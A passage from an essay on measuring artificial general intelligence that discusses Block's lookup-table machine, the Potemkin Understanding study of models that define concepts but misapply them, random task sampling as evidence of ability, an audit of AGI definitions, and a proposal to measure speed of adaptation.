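| Language models make things up | People have false memories and biases too, and are often confident about them |
| They have no model of the world | A world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different |
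| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions, and a reliable oracle would be intelligent |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to train is as good as one who took a year |

The chess reply matters most here because it leaves no role for learning efficiency. It is correct about chess, but as with the two mushroom sorters, equal skill at one task doesn't guarantee equal skill at a new one. The definition in *Nature* covers almost all cognitive tasks, including many that people have to learn on the job.

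The reply about false memories has a similar gap. We know roughly which mistakes to expect from people. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor could say in advance which questions she is likely to get wrong, and would probably be right. He thinks a language model's errors are less predictable. If he is right, we know less about the model than about the professor even when their error rates are the same.

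Another commenter there, David Duffy, defends the claim by comparing language models to neurological patients. Someone with Korsakoff's syndrome may not remember yesterday's conversation, but Duffy does not think this means the person lacks general intelligence. That seems consistent with how we use the term. But nobody would put such a patient in charge of a client's account for six months. Even if a system deserves to be called generally intelligent, we can infer little from that about whether it can do a particular job.

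### Ned Block's machine

Block's 1981 thought experiment takes accumulated skill to its limit. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends. The machine passes the Turing test only by looking things up, and Block concludes that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. Maudlin uses the same machine to argue against the definition in *Nature*. He says that a big enough lookup table could do any task that involves only typing, and that nobody would call it intelligent.

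The usual objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. The machine then needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. By the 27th turn it needs 10<sup>81</sup>, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Maudlin thinks this misses the point, since the example is only meant to show that good output and intelligence are different. He adds that language models have now shown that an unintelligent system with mostly good output does not have to be larger than the universe. This claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

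The table is too large for a real model to store. It has a trillion replies for the fourth turn alone, so a model with a trillion parameters would have only one parameter for each. A model that still makes sense at the twentieth turn must therefore be using something far more compact than stored replies. This doesn't establish general ability, because the model could hold many thousands of partial methods, each suited to a common kind of problem, and fail on problems that none of them fits.

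Critics often express this worry by saying that language models interpolate between examples they have seen and can't extrapolate beyond them. Several commenters on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) make this objection. Another commenter replies that the distinction is hard to apply. Text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the examples in some respect, and nobody can say precisely what range a model's training text covers. The objection would be stronger if its supporters named in advance a task that requires extrapolation.

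Block's machine is also a problem for tests of learning. Its table includes conversations in which the judge teaches it an invented language, so it would seem to learn the language from a few sentences. It would score near zero on Chollet's formula, because the solution was in the machine from the start. But a tester who could count only the examples it needed would give it a perfect score. Both measures require some knowledge of how the system came to behave as it does.

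### Why a few questions are enough for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. Someone who understands haikus can tell whether any poem is one, but an examiner doesn't need to test them on every poem. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to rule those out.

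Formally, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. Let *F*<sub>h</sub> be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub>,

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

So a person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must have the right interpretation.

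Suppose people hold only three views of what a haiku is: three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one here), three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines. An examiner then needs only one question to tell who has the correct view. If she shows people a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku, only those with the correct view will say no.

Suppose a machine holds a fourth view, that a haiku is any three lines of at most seven syllables each. It also answers no, so it passes, but it would accept a poem with lines of 5, 6 and 5. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

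They conclude that exams made for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This is slightly too strong, because an exam could happen to catch a model's misunderstandings even if they are unlike any person's. The exam fails only if it misses a misunderstanding that a model might have, but an examiner who has studied only people's mistakes can't rule this out.

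### How often models failed to apply what they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for such misunderstandings by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

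Some of the example poems came from competitions held after the models' training had ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

| Task, after a correct definition | Wrong answers, average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
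| Producing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing a text | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The classification figures here are half the published ones, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates so that 1 would represent guessing. Guessing would get 50 percent of these questions wrong, so 28 percent is a poor result. The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a lower classification average, equivalent to 22 percent wrong, but its figures for the individual models are unchanged and still average 28 percent wrong.

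In one case, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that breaks this rule. Few people who could state the rule and do the sum would make that mistake.

A longer exam helped only moderately. The researchers counted a concept as understood if a model that passed the exam then answered ten further classification questions correctly. Models did this in 19 percent of cases when the exam required only a correct definition, and in 40 percent when it also required four correct classifications.

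They also had each model produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate session to classify it as one or the other. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases on average. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o but under 2 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. This suggests that some of the inconsistency disappears when a model reasons before answering.

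### Criticism of the Potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human comparison. Students memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them, so people have potemkins too. The missing comparison is a serious omission because the argument depends on a difference between models and people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they don't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it.

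The essay also accuses them of doubling the rates to make them look worse. It then halves all three columns, although the study had doubled only the classification figures, so its figure of 20 percent for producing and editing examples should be 40. Even with its lower figures, the essay says people would probably do better and accepts the study as some evidence that language models generalise badly.

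Another weakness is that the study mainly tests models by having them define a concept. The internet is full of definitions of a haiku, so a model can learn to define one without learning to count syllables. The evidence in *Nature* is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a model that wins a gold medal at an olympiad has applied its mathematics to new problems. The study shows that asking for definitions, a popular kind of test, is misleading in machines, but it does not show how misleading harder tests are.

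The models in the study are also old, so the failure rates are little guide to the best models of late 2026, although the problem persists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models now pass a wide range of psychological tests designed for people, but that small changes to a test often make them fail. It also describes a "knowing-doing gap" between models' statements and their actions as agents.

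### The case for sampling tasks directly

The objections so far concern using exam scores to predict performance on other tasks. A tester can avoid much of this problem by sampling the tasks people care about. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands the material.

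Suppose a company has a list of 100,000 tasks that its office staff did last year. It gives a model 400 of them, drawn at random, and the model does 80 percent well. Its success rate on the whole list is then very likely between 76 and 84 percent. This conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, on whether the model's mistakes resemble a person's, on whether its skills have a common source, or on how much data it took to train.

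Preparation is also much less of a problem. If the company draws the tasks at random and keeps the draw secret, developers can raise the score only by making the model better at the list as a whole, which is what the company wants to measure. Dennett's quick-probe assumption then holds because of how the company chose the probes.

A puzzle score is much less direct evidence of whether a model can do the same tasks. We have to assume that a high score reflects efficient learning of puzzles, that this efficiency carries over to office work, and that the model will get the chance to learn the work. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only about half. The evidence on carry-over so far comes mostly from games. A broad sample of last year's tasks is clearly better evidence of whether a model can do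 them than an ARC score is.

This is the best defence of breadth, but it doesn't support the argument in *Nature*, because olympiad problems and PhD-level questions aren't a random sample of the cognitive tasks that people do. Testers prefer tasks with answers they can mark. If 60 percent of the tasks in a job are easy to mark, and a model does 90 percent of those well but only 40 percent of the rest, a benchmark made only of the easy-to-mark tasks will show 90 percent, when the model does 70 percent of all the tasks well.

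Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. On Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter attributes this to training on written opinions, which leave out considerations that often decide an appeal. An exam in legal reasoning would probably not detect the difference, but a random sample of a court's actual cases might.

A random sample also represents only the list of tasks it was drawn from. Suppose the model does 80 percent of familiar tasks well but only 30 percent of new kinds. If a tenth of next year's tasks are new, its success rate will fall to 75 percent. If half are new, it will fall to 55 percent. The faster the work changes, the more the company needs to know how well the model learns. Random sampling can partly measure this if the list includes tasks that required staff to learn something and the model gets the same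 instruction they did.

### An audit of the definitions

Whether a model counts as AGI depends heavily on which measure one accepts. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones compared what the main families of definitions imply for a typical claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence about these systems came from sources from 2024 and 2025.

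| What the definition measures | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence that it has happened |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of cognitive abilities | No |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No |
| Nothing, because the term is too unclear | Declines to answer |

The scale in the third row comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which placed the best language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". The fourth row includes Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery.

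One family of measures supports the claim and four do not, but that doesn't tell us which measures are wrong. A defender of the *Nature* comment could say that the skill-acquisition family is too strict, since a system that can do everything people do would not count as generally intelligent if it had learned slowly. Chollet could say that the performance family is too loose, because it would count a system whose developers had prepared it for each test. Aguilera Briones thinks more evidence about what systems can do will not settle this, because the definitions measure different quantities.

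The audit is most useful in explaining why the claim sounds convincing. The claim uses the "well-educated adult" from the demanding definition based on cognitive abilities, but it counts successes as permissively as the performance definitions do. A model that beats such an adult on many tasks may still score zero for storing memories, as GPT-5 did. The comment in *Nature* sets a higher bar than the claim in the audit, "almost all" tasks instead of "many", so the audit's verdicts don't apply to it directly. But it still needs a sample that justifies the word "almost".

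One person selected the definitions, devised the criteria and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones says others still need to repeat the exercise. He also recommends asking who wrote a definition and who profits from the result it gives, since contracts and regulations may depend on whether AGI has arrived. An interested party's definition can still be sound, but it is a poor choice for a public standard unless someone independent can check and revise it.

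### Measuring the speed of adaptation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, rejects the first premise of the argument in *Nature*, that people have general intelligence. It argues that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. Its example is chess, which it says humans are bad at as a species. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player of all time, plays badly by the standards of an ordinary chess program.

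Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general with universal intelligence. He says a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have. These statements can both be true, and the four researchers in *Nature* could also accept the reply, because they require only the abilities of an ordinary person, whatever we call those abilities.

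Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to use human performance as the standard.

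Speed differs from efficiency, however. Suppose one system masters a game in a day by playing ten million simulated rounds, while another takes a week and plays a hundred. The first adapts faster, but the second learns far more from each round. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of self-play and large-scale simulation, so their measure could favour the first system, and a developer could improve a system's score by buying more processors. They mention efficiency and "realistic resource constraints" at the end, but a tester can't compare two speeds without fixing the resources.

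They also argue that definitions based on performance are impractical because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so they could never all be tested. They overlook sampling. A random sample of 400 tasks gives almost the same precision for a list of ten thousand tasks as for one of ten million. Their objection applies only where nobody can draw up a list, and there it also applies to their own proposal, because measuring speed of adaptation still requires choosing tasks. They limit the scope to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define that term.

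Their case for specialisation makes the choice of tasks even more important. They argue that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, because tasks can compete for a system's capacity. If learning one skill can interfere with learning another, a system that learns to fold proteins quickly may be slow to learn to fold laundry. They could answer that the same learning method can produce a different specialist for each job. The tester would then have to measure the method on several unrelated jobs, because its speed on one would be weak evidence of its speed on the others.
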